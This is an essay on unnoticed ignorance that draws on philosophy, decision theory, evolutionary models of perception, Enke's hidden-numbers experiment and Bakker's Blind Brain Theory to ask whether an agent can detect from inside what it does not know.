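# Unnoticed ignorance: how an agent can lack the concept of what it does not know, and whether it can find out from inside

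## What is it to lack even the concept of what you do not know?

Unnoticed ignorance is ignorance that a person does not know they have. Someone who has forgotten a friend's birthday usually knows this and can ask, but someone from a culture without birthdays lacks the concept and so would not think to ask. Philosophers, logicians, economists and psychologists all study this kind of ignorance. The term "unknown unknowns" is best known from a press briefing on 12 February 2002, when the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, told a journalist that besides the things we know we do not know there are "the ones we don't know we don't know". According to *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), his answer inadvertently publicized a problem that economic theorists had already taken up again. Michael Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces the vocabulary to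 a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin, whose view of ignorance others later reduced to a two-by-two table of known and unknown knowns and unknowns.

R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian novelist who also writes on the philosophy of mind, developed a more ambitious version of the idea in *On Alien Philosophy* (2017). He holds that each kind of agent has its own characteristic pattern of such ignorance, and that evolution makes this the normal condition of a mind. If he is right, an agent that cannot notice what it is missing would seem unable to find out unless someone else pointed to the gap. Whether that is so depends a good deal on the kind of ignorance.

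### Gamma rays, known and unknown

Gamma rays are very high-energy electromagnetic radiation that humans cannot sense. Suppose a physicist's detector has counted more of them overnight than she expected. Her sample may be more active than she thought, or the electronics may have drifted, and she knows that she cannot tell which. This is a known unknown, a question that an agent can pose and knows it cannot answer. This sort of ignorance is fairly easy to deal with, because she also knows to recalibrate and count again. Vogt and Haas, in *Ignorance and Investigation*, call it Investigative Ignorance and find it in Socrates, who admits that he cannot say what the good is and keeps thinking about it for that reason.

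A physicist in 1910 is certain that gamma rays are pairs of opposite charges travelling together, a theory William Henry Bragg defended in those years. The physicist has the concept of a gamma ray, and he has considered what gamma rays are and reached a false belief. That belief feels to him just like knowledge, so he would leave the nature of gamma rays off a list of open problems in physics.

He also does not know that he is ignorant. Second-order ignorance is not knowing whether one is ignorant about a given question. It often accompanies false belief but can occur without it. Suppose another physicist holds the correct theory only because she misread a paper that argued for the wrong one. Her beliefs about gamma rays are all true, but she reached the theory by luck, so she does not know that it is correct, and she is unaware of this. Whether she counts as ignorant about gamma rays is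 disputed. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) describe two views in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*. She is ignorant on the Standard View, which defines ignorance as not knowing, but not on the New View, which defines it as the absence of true belief.

A resident of Alexandria in 300 BC was exposed all her life to gamma rays from the potassium in the soil and in her own bones. She did not believe in them, doubt them or wonder about them, because the idea had never entered her mind. This state is called unawareness. She could have given a long and honest list of things she did not know, such as the source of the Nile and the distance to the sun, but gamma rays would not have been on it. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, a paper on formal models of knowledge, explains that an agent who is unaware of a proposition cannot contemplate a world where it is true or one where it is false, because the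 proposition does not exist in the model as the agent sees it.

Smithson thinks the difference between the physicist of 1910 and the Alexandrian is probably the most important one in the whole subject, because people react differently to learning of each kind of ignorance and have to correct it differently. Popular talk of unknown unknowns groups the two together. The physicist must give up a belief, while the Alexandrian has no belief to give up and would have to start considering a new topic.

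The philosopher Rik Peels distinguishes six varieties of ignorance, according to the summary of his book *Ignorance* (2023) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In three of them, the person has never considered the matter. A modern physicist may never have asked herself whether bananas emit gamma rays, but would say yes if asked, since bananas contain potassium. Peels calls this unconsidered ignorance. She may also never have asked how many gamma rays crossed her office last Tuesday, and would need evidence to answer. He calls this deep ignorance. The Alexandrian lacks the concepts needed to consider either question, which is complete ignorance. In the other three varieties, the person has considered the matter and has either got it wrong, suspended judgment or not made up their mind.

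| Person | Can pose the question? | Knows of the ignorance? | Vogt and Haas | Peels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist unsure of a reading | Yes | Yes | Investigative Ignorance | Suspending or undecided ignorance |
| Physicist with a wrong theory | Yes, and thinks it settled | No | Presumed Knowledge | Disbelieving ignorance |
| Alexandrian in 300 BC | No | No | Complete Ignorance | Complete ignorance |

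The reviewer doubts that six are enough and proposes additions, including "ignoring ignorance". Someone may have the concepts and the evidence but never have considered the question, and still fail to form a true belief when another person makes him consider it. If this occurs, raising the missing question does not always cure the ignorance.

### A missing answer and a missing question

Why treat a missing concept as anything more than a very large missing answer? Thomas Hofweber, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina, has a simple reply in an essay for the Blog of the APA, *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (2017). Coming to know something takes two achievements. To know that mercury is toxic, one first has to be able to represent mercury as toxic, in thought or in language, and then one needs good enough reasons to hold that the representation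 is accurate. Either can fail without the other. Nobody will ever learn whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even, though a child can understand the question. With the expansion of the universe, by contrast, much of the labour went into being able to frame the thought. (Hofweber gives the name "deep ignorance" to failure at the representing stage, which is close to what Peels calls complete ignorance and is not what Peels calls deep.)

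Logic gives a sharper version of the same point. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III of England. William knew that England could avoid a war with France. He had no concept of nuclear war. Now compare two statements:

- England can avoid war with France.
- England can avoid war with France, and either England can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot.

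The added clause is a tautology, so the two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances. If ignorance were only a failure to rule out enough circumstances, William could not be ignorant of one statement and not of the other. But it would be odd to say that he knew the second, when he could not have begun the reasoning that leads to it. So Kubyshkina and Petrolo include two sources of ignorance in their definition. An agent is ignorant of whether something is so if it is true in some of the possibilities open to her and false in others, or if she does not grasp its topic. More information of the kind she already collects can remove only the first source.

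The difference matters to anyone making a decision. The textbook method is to list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability and a value, and choose the option with the best expected value. Devjani Roy and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Ignorance*, follow the economist Frank Knight in separating risk, where outcomes and probabilities are both known, from uncertainty, where only the outcomes are known. They use "ignorance" for a third case, where some of the possible outcomes are not known either. A cautious person can widen her error bars only for outcomes she has listed. Because the probabilities she gave those outcomes already add up to one, she has left none for an outcome she hasn't thought of.

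Roy and Zeckhauser call this ignorance "primary" when the decision maker does not notice it and "recognized" when she knows that important outcomes remain hidden from her. Primary ignorance is hard to study in the laboratory because asking a subject whether she has overlooked something makes her aware that she might have. As they put it, "Merely raising the possibility of ignorance would give away the game." They turn instead to novels and plays, where readers can watch characters blunder without prompting them. Fiction is weak evidence about real people, because it shows what writers found believable.

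The ease of that step suggests caution about the word "unaware", which can mean either failing to attend to something or being unable to conceive of it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Conan Doyle story in which Inspector Gregory has not thought about the dog that did nothing in the night-time until Sherlock Holmes mentions it. Gregory understands Holmes at once, whereas a person who could not conceive of the event would not understand the remark in any language. Similarly, a remark about gamma rays would have helped a distracted physicist, but it would have meant nothing to the Alexandrian until somebody had taught her a good deal else.

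In all these cases, someone does not know a truth that a sentence could state. Peels himself allows that one can also be ignorant of an object one has never encountered, or of how to do something. Shamik Dasgupta's *Inexpressible Ignorance* (2015) describes a stranger case. Suppose that space is a fixed container with its own places, as Newton held. Then everything in the universe could have been a metre to one side of where it is, with every distance between things unchanged. So we seem not to know where in the container we are. But when we try to state what we do not know, we find only sentences whose truth we can already judge, such as "We are here", which we know is true, and "We are over there", which we know is false. We still have the sense that there is something we do not know.

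The example is open to dispute. Perhaps the puzzle only shows that there are no such places, and so nothing to be ignorant of. Or perhaps there is a proposition here that human beings cannot grasp, in which case we are in roughly the position the Alexandrian was in with gamma rays. I would not rely much on either view. The case still makes it plausible that people can recognise that they are ignorant, and say what their ignorance concerns, without being able to say what they are missing.

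### What an agent is not equipped to question

Bakker calls the ignorances that an agent "cannot even begin to question" its neglect structure. "Neglect" here does not imply blame, as it would for someone who should have looked, like Gregory. The ignorances form a structure because they are characteristic of a kind of agent and follow from how agents of that kind take in and use information.

A neglect structure is better read as a description of the questions a creature cannot raise with the equipment it has than as a list of what that kind of creature can never know, because new equipment might let it raise more. The Alexandrian has no sense organ for gamma rays because no human has one, but she lacks the concept of them because of the century she lives in. Humans later acquired the concept without any change to their eyes.

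Lacking a concept can also leave an agent with errors it cannot see. Bakker calls these "unknown half-knowns", because the information that would correct them is itself an unknown unknown. Suppose the Alexandrian believes that a sealed stone chamber keeps out every kind of ray. She is right about sunlight and lamplight, and her belief would pass a hundred tests with them. But it is false, because the stones themselves give off gamma rays. She could not describe an observation that would refute her, whereas the physicist of 1910, who was also wrong, could agree with his critics on what sort of experiment would decide between them. Half-knowns are probably more dangerous than plain gaps, because agents use them, and they work often enough that agents trust them.

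### Finding out from inside

Smithson argues that nobody, including the Alexandrian, could discover such a gap in themselves. If I say "I do not know that I do not know X", then X is either something I wrongly think I know or something I am not aware of at all. In the first case, I am claiming to hold a belief that I also take to be false, which makes no sense. In the second, I cannot mention X, let alone call my unawareness a mistake. So only somebody else can truthfully attribute a present unknown unknown to me. Smithson therefore advises spending time with people whose knowledge differs from our own, and adds that most of us instead pick friends who share our blind spots.

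The argument works for any X that the speaker has to name, but it does not apply to the claim "there is something of which I am unaware", which names nothing. A proofreader may be confident in each of her corrections and still reasonably expect that errors remain in the book. So even if Smithson is right about any particular X, an agent might come to know that it is unaware of something.

Hofweber offers an argument of this kind. A squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, but we can. Another creature might likewise be able to represent facts that we cannot, and it would be lucky if our brains were just good enough to represent everything there is. We should therefore expect there to be facts that no human can represent, although we cannot give an example. In the second part of his essay (2017), he adds that there might be many such facts all around us,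 and that they need not be rare exceptions tied to consciousness or art.

This seems to me a reasonable bet, but it does little to establish that the gap exists, because a creature that could represent every fact might compare itself with the squirrel and reason the same way. Its conclusion would then be false, and it could not tell this from the argument. I would like a method whose result depends on whether the gap exists.

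Detection from inside means finding one's ignorance with one's present data, concepts and self-monitoring, without another observer or a new instrument. This reference divides it into three grades to compare evidence from very different fields. Bakker does not use these grades.

- **Existence:** the agent finds that something is missing. A man assembles a bookcase, follows every step as he understands it, and has one screw left over.
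- **Location:** the agent finds where it is missing. A reader turns a page and the numbering jumps from 212 to 215.
- **Content:** the agent finds what it is. A cook tastes the soup and realises that she forgot the salt.

The everyday examples are easy because each person already has the concept of the missing thing and gets a signal: a screw in the hand, a wrong number, a flat taste. A person whose unawareness is like the Alexandrian's has neither the concept nor a signal.

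Someone with few of the relevant concepts can also reach some of the grades without fully reaching the others. *Partial Awareness* (2018), a paper in formal logic, describes someone who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows that some property sets them apart from ordinary computers, but not which one. She can still draw substantive conclusions, for instance about whether she would want one. She knows that the gap exists and where it is, but very little about its content. She learned of the gap from the magazine, so the example shows that a mind can have this kind of partial knowledge, but leaves open whether it could have found the gap unaided. Roy and Zeckhauser ask for something similar when they recommend that decision makers quickly scan for outcomes beyond their horizon. A decision maker may know that such an outcome threatens without knowing its nature.

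The history of gamma rays followed the same order. Paul Villard found them in 1900 using a sample of radium and photographic plates. No one in Alexandria had either. He could establish that radium gave off something besides the rays physicists already knew, and that a magnet did not bend it. The question of what it was stayed open, and Bragg later gave a wrong answer.

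## Why would evolution produce agents that do not notice what they miss?

Bakker thinks that unnoticed ignorance is normal because noticing it would usually cost an animal more than it gained. His argument has four steps:

1. Sensing the world takes energy and time, and so does monitoring one's own senses.
2. Natural selection preserves a costly sensitivity only if it affected how many offspring an animal's ancestors left.
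3. A warning that information is missing is itself information. An animal needs some mechanism to produce it, and that mechanism has a cost too.
4. So animals will lack such warnings except where the warnings paid for themselves. Elsewhere they will act as if the information they have were all they need.

By default, an animal treats the information it has as all it needs, because nothing signals that some is missing. It can do this without believing that its information is complete. That belief would require the concept of incomplete information, which most animals probably lack.

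### The frog and the fishhook

As boys, Bakker and his friends caught frogs by swinging a fishhook on a string over the edge of a pond. The frogs struck at the hook, and the boys concluded that frogs were too stupid to tell hooks from flies. In his blog post *Flies, Frogs, and Fishhooks* (2018), Bakker now explains the mistake by how frogs evolved. Their vision evolved to catch flies "as cheaply as possible", and for nearly all of their history they never encountered fishhooks. A frog that could tell hooks from flies would have caught no more flies than its neighbours, and hooks were not killing the frogs that couldn't, so selection did not favour the ability.

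The frog cannot tell a hook from a fly and has no sign that it is missing a difference, so it strikes at the hook as readily as it would at a fly. A cook with two unlabelled jars, one of salt and one of sugar, cannot tell them apart by looking either, but she knows this, so she tastes them.

Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, recounts two descriptions of what a frog's visual system detects. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, in their 1959 study of frog vision, wrote of accessible bugs, while the philosopher Ruth Millikan prefers "frog food". On both descriptions, a frog that responds to a hook is making an error. Bakker thinks that talk of error is a human shortcut that lets us predict what frogs will do without knowing anything about their evolution. His argument about resources requires only that frogs respond to hooks and flies in the same way, whether or not responding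 to a hook is an error.

He applies the story to the boys as well. They knew nothing about frog eyes or natural selection, and this did not trouble them, because they could fill their bucket using their theory, and knowing more biology would not have helped them catch more frogs.

Human sight has a gap of this sort that anyone can check. The field of view ends somewhere near the ears, but people see no dark border around it. Bakker writes that vision "trails into oblivion instead of darkness". To see a border, a person would have to see something beyond it.

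### A detector that does not pay

A calculation with invented numbers shows how selection can favor frogs that cannot detect hooks. Suppose that a frog that never meets a hook leaves one unit of offspring, that one frog in 1,000 meets a hook before it breeds, and that the hook always kills. Frogs without a hook detector then leave an average of 0.999 units. Frogs with a perfect detector never die on a hook, but the detector uses enough energy to reduce their offspring by 1%, so they leave only 0.99 units. If the two types start in equal numbers and breed true, after 100 generations there will be about two and a half frogs without a detector for every frog with one.

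| Frogs that meet a fatal hook | Expected offspring without the detector | Expected offspring with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The detector breaks even when hooks kill one frog in a hundred, and in a heavily fished pond it would spread.

A vaguer warning might be no more useful to a frog than a hook detector. Suppose a frog could not recognise hooks but sometimes paused before striking, as if something might be wrong. It would miss flies that left during the pause. If the missed meals cut its offspring by 1%, it would do no better than the frog with the detector, and pausing might not save it from the hook anyway.

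People face the same trade-off. A person makes thousands of small choices a day, and she could stop at each one to ask what she has overlooked. One pause takes almost no time, but if she paused every time she would get very little done. So it makes sense for her to go ahead unless something stands out, even though she will sometimes miss something she should have stopped for.

The calculation so far covers only one rare danger, but a frog faces more than one, and a single alarm might catch them all, which counts against Bakker. If there are twenty dangers, each of which kills one frog in 1,000, an unprotected frog can expect about 0.98 units, and an alarm that caught all twenty would save more than the 1% it uses. So the argument that detection uses too many resources is better at explaining why animals lack specialised detectors than why they would lack a general sense that something is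 wrong.

But a general alarm needs something to react to, such as an odd smell or a disagreement between two senses. If a hook looks exactly like a fly to the frog, the alarm will not go off, even if it takes no energy to run.

### Umwelt and the motionless earth

The idea that an animal's world contains only what it can sense is older than Bakker. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, working in Germany in the early twentieth century, used the word Umwelt for the world as a species senses it. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, then drops and finds a place to bite by touch and warmth. The tick's world does not include the mammal's colour or the tree's shape.

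Nordli and Todd (2022), in *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality*, connect the Umwelt to research on how decision rules fit the surroundings in which animals use them. In their model, an animal can sense only some features of its environment, and it chooses what to do based on its goal and what it perceives. Features it cannot perceive play no part in the choice but may still affect whether the action succeeds. Because the animal tends to repeat what has worked, it can adjust to something it will never sense, provided that it survives its failures.

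Uexküll described what a species' world contains. Bakker tries to explain why the species doesn't notice the limits of that world. He extends the explanation from the senses to thought, including what he calls medial neglect, the mind's poor awareness of its own workings.

His historical example is the belief that the earth stands still. The earth carries us around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, but people have no sense that registers steady motion, and no one's survival depended on having one. People therefore assumed by default that the earth was still, and for most of them the question of whether it moved did not come up.

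The sky gave people no reason to ask whether the earth turns, because it would have looked the same either way. *#interfacetheory*, a Psychonomic Society commentary on perception and evolution, recounts that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein reportedly asked a friend why people find it natural to assume that the sun goes around the earth. The friend replied that it just looks that way, and Wittgenstein asked what it would have looked like if the earth had been turning.

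Aristotle considered whether the earth moves, and he had a good argument that it does not. If the earth travelled, we would see the stars from different places, and they should seem to shift, as nearby trees shift against a distant hill when we walk past. This apparent shift is called parallax, and nobody had seen any. The reasoning was fair, but the stars are much farther away than Aristotle supposed. Even Alpha Centauri, one of the nearest, shifts by only about 1.5 arcseconds over the year, and people struggle to see anything under 60 with the naked eye. Friedrich Bessel used a telescope to measure the parallax of a star in 1838.

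Aristotle could not see where his eyesight fell short, because a shift too small to see looks the same as no shift. So he could go from "we see none" to "there is none" without feeling that he had skipped a step.

Still, humans can escape a default more easily than a frog can. Within about a century of Aristotle, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the earth goes around the sun, and he explained the lack of parallax by placing the stars immensely far away. He had no better instruments than Aristotle and could not show that he was right, but he had found, by thinking, the assumption on which Aristotle's argument depended.

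### Cheap perception against accurate perception

Bakker argues from examples, while *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) comes closer to testing whether evolution favors perception that uses few resources. Many perception researchers assume that animals with more accurate perceptions are fitter. Mark and colleagues built games in which ways of perceiving compete, and the more successful ones become more common in the next generation.

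In the simplest game there are three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. One kind of agent sees the exact amount in each. Another sees only two colours, green if the food is above a boundary and red if it is not, and picks a green territory at random if there is one. The game penalizes each agent for every bit of information it uses, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The two-colour agent uses three bits and the exact agent about twenty.

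The best boundary for a two-colour agent is about 58. By the formulas of Mark and colleagues, an agent that uses this boundary and chooses first can expect about 70 units of food, compared with about 75 for exact knowledge and about 50 for a blind guess. Coarse perception therefore gives it roughly three quarters of the benefit of exact knowledge with 15% of the information. In the contest, the two-colour agent drives the exact agent to extinction for most positions of the boundary.

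The two-colour agent wins partly because the rules of the game let it choose first whenever it meets an exact agent, since seeing more takes more time. At the best boundary, this head start is enough by itself, and the two-colour agent would win even if information required no energy.

A later version of the game changes what food is worth. More is often not better: a thirsty mouse may do better with a little dew than with a large lake. So the payoff now peaks at a middling quantity and falls away on both sides. Three kinds of agent compete:

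- The exact agent sees every quantity, as before.
- The ordered agent sees three colours that run from low to high.
- The "interface" agent also sees three colours, but they track payoff, so that very small and very large quantities look the same.

The interface agent took over when the exact agent's information used up more than about 4.3% of its expected payoff. Below that threshold, the exact agent won. The threshold was lower in richer environments, falling to 2.8% with thirty territories and 0.5% with thirty resources in each territory. The ordered agent died out whenever the starting population included interface agents.

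The interface agent is a small model of neglect. It cannot tell scarcity from excess, and it has no colour to signal that the two may differ. Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can eliminate accurate perception, not that it always will. They model agents that never learn, in environments that never change.

### When accuracy pays

Critics have attacked the interface result by giving the agents more to do. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. To lay eggs, the frog would only need to see pools as good or bad, so very fresh and very salty pools could look alike. But it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. When it is hungry, it needs to tell fresh pools from salty ones, and it can't if both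 just look bad.

An agent could manage with interface perception if its perception changed with its goals, but perception mostly does not work like that. A stick looks the same whether we want firewood or a weapon. One fixed way of seeing has to serve every purpose, including some that have not come up yet. In evolutionary simulations by Berke and colleagues, the difference between interface perception and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

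Martínez reaches a similar result with only two sources of information. His model is based on bark beetles, which choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. The best trees have a weak smell if their bark is dark and a strong smell if it is light, so the beetle cannot tell which trees are good by smell alone. It does best when its sense of smell faithfully signals the strength of the smell and the rest of the beetle combines that signal with what its eyes detect. The beetle's expected score is then 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface strategy, on a scale where the best possible tree scores 1. With a single cue and a single peak the order was reversed, at 0.48 for faithful signals and 0.67 for the interface.

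The psychologist Shimon Edelman makes a more general objection. He accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can be truthful about relations and that selection should favour this kind of truth.

These objections weaken Hoffman's claim that perception misrepresents the world more than they weaken Bakker's argument, which needs only the claim that perception leaves things out. The beetle in Martínez's model ranks smells correctly but senses nothing else about the tree. Having more goals makes more differences worth sensing, but only if they are relevant to at least one of those goals. The difference between radium and lead did not matter to anything an ancient frog or human was trying to do.

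Neither side's models test Bakker's claim about warnings, because their designers gave no agent a way to monitor its own perception. The simulations therefore don't show whether an agent that spent a few resources on a signal that it may be missing something would be outcompeted. They support the idea that evolution produces senses that use few resources, but they leave open whether it produces animals that get no hint that their senses miss things.

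### Hidden numbers

People often behave as Bakker would predict even when they have every concept they need. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" for our tendency to judge from the information in front of us without asking what is missing. For *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke ran an experiment at the University of Bonn in which he paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150.

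Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed her the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as her guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin, so they knew how the numbers were selected.

In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, which average 110. A participant who saw a 150 first and guessed "above" would then see the other three high numbers. She could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70 in this game, so counting each hidden number as 70 would give her an estimate of 110. If she forgot the hidden numbers and averaged the four on her screen, she would get 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group whose screens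 showed a 70 in place of each hidden low number.

Enke then looked for the rule that best fit each person's answers. Of the 224 participants in three versions of the task, 51 (23%) ignored the hidden numbers completely. About a third came close to the correct rule. The others were mostly inconsistent, though on average they also gave the hidden numbers too little weight.

The most likely explanation for this is that many participants never thought of the hidden numbers at all. Lack of ability does not explain much of it, because almost 80% of participants answered correctly when Enke asked directly what numbers from the low or the high half would average. The selective display was not the whole problem either. In another version, the program chose at random which numbers to show, so participants had no bias to correct for, yet many still averaged only the numbers they could see. People also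 neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even though those numbers were no harder to infer.

Enke tested whether feedback would make participants think of the hidden numbers. Participants did six tasks and learned the true average after each, but then neglected the hidden numbers as much as anyone else. This may be because the hidden numbers vary, so even the correct rule misses the true average in many rounds, and a participant who was wrong could blame bad luck.

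In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw two other people's answers to the same task. Most participants kept their own answers.

Participants did much better when given a one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers the program had not shown. Feedback had given them evidence that something was wrong but had not directed them to those numbers. With the hint, the median fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is the correct rule and 1 is complete neglect.

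Like Inspector Gregory with the dog, these participants had every concept they needed but failed to think of something. The hint would not have helped someone who lacked the concept of a hidden number. The experiment is good evidence that people treat visible information as sufficient, but it cannot show whether they do so because of natural selection or habits learned at school, where a problem usually comes with all the numbers it needs.

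### Evidence of selection

Selection may not be the reason an animal lacks a trait, even if lacking it is useful. A frog may have no hook detector because the benefit would not have justified the resources a detector used. It may also have none because no mutation ever produced one, or because a frog's eye could not make out a hook without being completely rebuilt. The frog would behave the same way in each case, but Bakker's argument would explain the missing detector only in the first.

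A biologist could test these explanations by fishing one pond for many generations and leaving a similar one alone. If the frogs in the fished pond became wary of hooks, they were able to evolve that ability. If the wary frogs then declined relative to ordinary ones once the fishing stopped, wariness was a disadvantage when there were no hooks to avoid. Bakker has no evidence of this kind, either for hooks or for warnings about missing information.

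His argument makes no predictions unless someone estimates a warning's benefits and drawbacks beforehand. Otherwise it is hard to disprove, because whether or not an animal has the warning, one can infer afterward that the balance of benefits and drawbacks favored that outcome.

Some animals do have warnings that they are likely to make a mistake. In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues reported training a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let the dolphin skip the trial. The dolphin used it mostly when the lower tone was close to 2,100 hertz, where a mistake was likely. Rhesus monkeys have similarly declined memory tests that they would probably have failed.

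Researchers disagree about how these animals do this. The dolphin may have been monitoring its own uncertainty, or it may simply have learned that tones just under 2,100 hertz rarely earned a fish. Either way, it had some means of not acting on information that wasn't good enough. So animals do not always assume by default that their information is sufficient. We would expect this from the toy calculation, because animals meet ambiguous sights and sounds every day, and a way to handle them would soon be worth having.

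The dolphin's uncertainty is consistent with Bakker's account. The dolphin had learned to answer the question, so the answer was a known unknown, and the sound it heard made the question difficult. The frog had no such difficulty, because the hook looked like a fly to it.

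## Why would a mind be badly placed to see its own workings?

The dolphin could decline a tone it found hard to judge, but this gave it no idea of how it judged tones. People are in much the same position. You can recognise a friend across the street in less than a second, and if someone asks how, you may mention her hair or her walk, but not the nerve cells that had to fire first, because you noticed none of them.

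This is medial neglect, the basis of Bakker's Blind Brain Theory in *The Last Magic Show* (2012). He begins with an estimate that the human brain performs 38,000 trillion operations a second, very few of which reach awareness. He argues that the missing information explains several puzzling features of consciousness, including the first-person point of view. The figure alone proves little, because a pocket calculator also carries out far more operations than it displays, and that doesn't make its answers misleading. Bakker therefore has to explain which information is missing and why nobody notices its absence.

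### Too busy and too complicated

Bakker gives two reasons why a brain would track itself badly. The first, which he calls indisposition, is that a system is not free to process itself while it is processing something else, as your visual system does when you look at a tree.

Looking back a moment later does not help much. In *From Scripture to Fantasy* (2017), Bakker argues that each moment of experience takes up our whole capacity for experience, so it displaces the moment before, and memory keeps only a little of what was there. He writes that lost information "does not exist for the system, even as something lost". He illustrates the loss with an example from Kahneman, in which patients' later ratings of the total pain of a medical procedure follow the average of the worst moment and the end, regardless of the procedure's length. A patient whose pain peaked at 8 out of 10 and ended at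 2 would rate it at about 5, whether it lasted ten minutes or twenty.

That is too strong for this case, because the patient probably knows roughly how long the procedure took and could tell you. She leaves the duration out when she rates the pain, much as Enke's participants left out hidden numbers they could have worked out.

Two systems can also get around indisposition by observing each other, as two cameras can photograph each other. Bakker accepts this for the senses, since we can see where touch ends and where hearing is mistaken. So one part of the brain might be able to track another.

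His second reason, complexity, limits how far this could go. Suppose it took one nerve cell to track another in full. A brain could then track at most half of itself, and the cells doing the tracking would go untracked and could do nothing else.

But a driver can know that she is low on petrol without understanding her engine. The fuel gauge is accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the car. Complexity is therefore a good reason to expect self-monitoring to be selective, but a poor reason to expect it to mislead. Bakker's reason for expecting it to mislead is evolutionary. Our ancestors benefited from knowing that a name was on the tip of their tongue but not from knowing how the brain stores names, so we should not expect to have inherited a way of finding out how it does.

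### A limit with one side

You can see that a garden wall is a boundary because you can see or imagine both sides of it. Your visual field has no visible border, and its edge has only a near side. Bakker calls this a "limit-with-one-side". He thinks every sense has limits of this kind, and that thought has them too.

We know that our field of view is limited, but the philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Knowledge of One's Visual Field*, thinks that explaining how we know this is harder than it looks. We don't see the border, and we can't introspect it, because introspection gives us our visual experiences but not the point where they stop. He also denies that we infer it. Moving a hand up and down and from side to side in front of your eyes is enough to make you aware of a roughly round field about 180 degrees wide. McGinn concludes that the standard theories of knowledge have missed this kind of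 knowledge.

The hand test looks much like an inference, though. You can still feel your hand when you can no longer see it. Someone who had no feeling in the arm, and who also believed that things cease to exist when they go out of view, would learn nothing from the test. The rest of us find the edge of our vision by comparing two sources of information, feeling and sight, and noticing that the first continues where the second stops. We can therefore detect from inside both that the limit exists and where it is.

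For thought, the comparison is much harder to make. Nobody has a second sense that keeps track of their reasoning while they reason.

People also misjudge how much they see within their visual field. The eye picks up fine detail only in a patch about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, yet most of us have the impression that the whole scene is sharp. In *Observers overestimate how much they see across the visual field*, Cohen, Feibes and Shanahan (2025) asked people to predict how far from the centre of their gaze they could still tell Taylor Swift from Margot Robbie, or a fully coloured scene from one with washed-out edges. When tested, people turned out to have overestimated the distance. In an earlier virtual-reality experiment (2020), Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson removed the colour from everything except the area around the viewer's gaze. Almost a third of the viewers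 failed to notice even when less than 5% of the display was still in colour.

These viewers knew what colour is, but had no signal that it had gone. This is good evidence that perception can have limits that people don't notice, but weaker evidence about thought. Vision has a spatial layout and must stop somewhere, while distant sounds fade. It is not obvious what an edge of thinking would be.

### How do you know you are not a zombie?

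Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. Fred Dretske asked in an essay how any of us knows that we are not zombies. He accepted that we do know it, but had difficulty saying what the knowledge is based on. Bakker thinks this difficulty is the same phenomenon as medial neglect.

Dretske argues that nothing you are aware of shows that you are aware of it. When you watch the Olympics on television, you see the gymnast by seeing a picture. When you watch your son do somersaults in the living room, there is no picture to notice. Your brain represents him, but those representations make you aware of him without your being aware of them. So if you try to examine your experience of your son more closely, you only find out more about your son, and he would be turning the same somersaults if a zombie were in your chair.

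Dretske argues that it is true but trivial to say we know by introspection that we are not zombies, because "introspection" is just our word for however we know our own minds. An explanation would have to identify something we are aware of that differs between us and a zombie.

Bakker instead asks the easier question of how a species like ours could come to report that it is aware. He answers that evolution gave us a few ways of monitoring ourselves that used minimal resources and were good enough for our ancestors' purposes. He says they let us know that we are not zombies "barely, if at all".

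That conclusion goes further than Dretske's argument. You can know something without being able to point to your evidence, as you probably do with the capital of France. And many people think they need no evidence to know their own experience. In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) traces this view to Descartes and rejects it. As he describes the view, we can be wrong about an object's colour but not about how the colour seems to us, because with consciousness there is no gap between appearance and reality.

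The Cartesian view is most persuasive about whether you are in pain now, and much less persuasive about what caused the pain or what sort of thing pain is. Bakker's theory could still be true if people were always right about whether they were in pain but had no special insight into its cause or nature.

### When a gap looks like a feature

If Bakker is right, introspection is a collection of practical shortcuts, each suited to a small range of problems, and we get no signal when we leave that range. He compares this with anosognosia, in which patients do not notice their own deficits. *Metacognitive Myopia*, a psychological review, describes a similar weakness in ordinary judgment, in which people can be remarkably sensitive to complicated samples of information but still assume the samples are valid.

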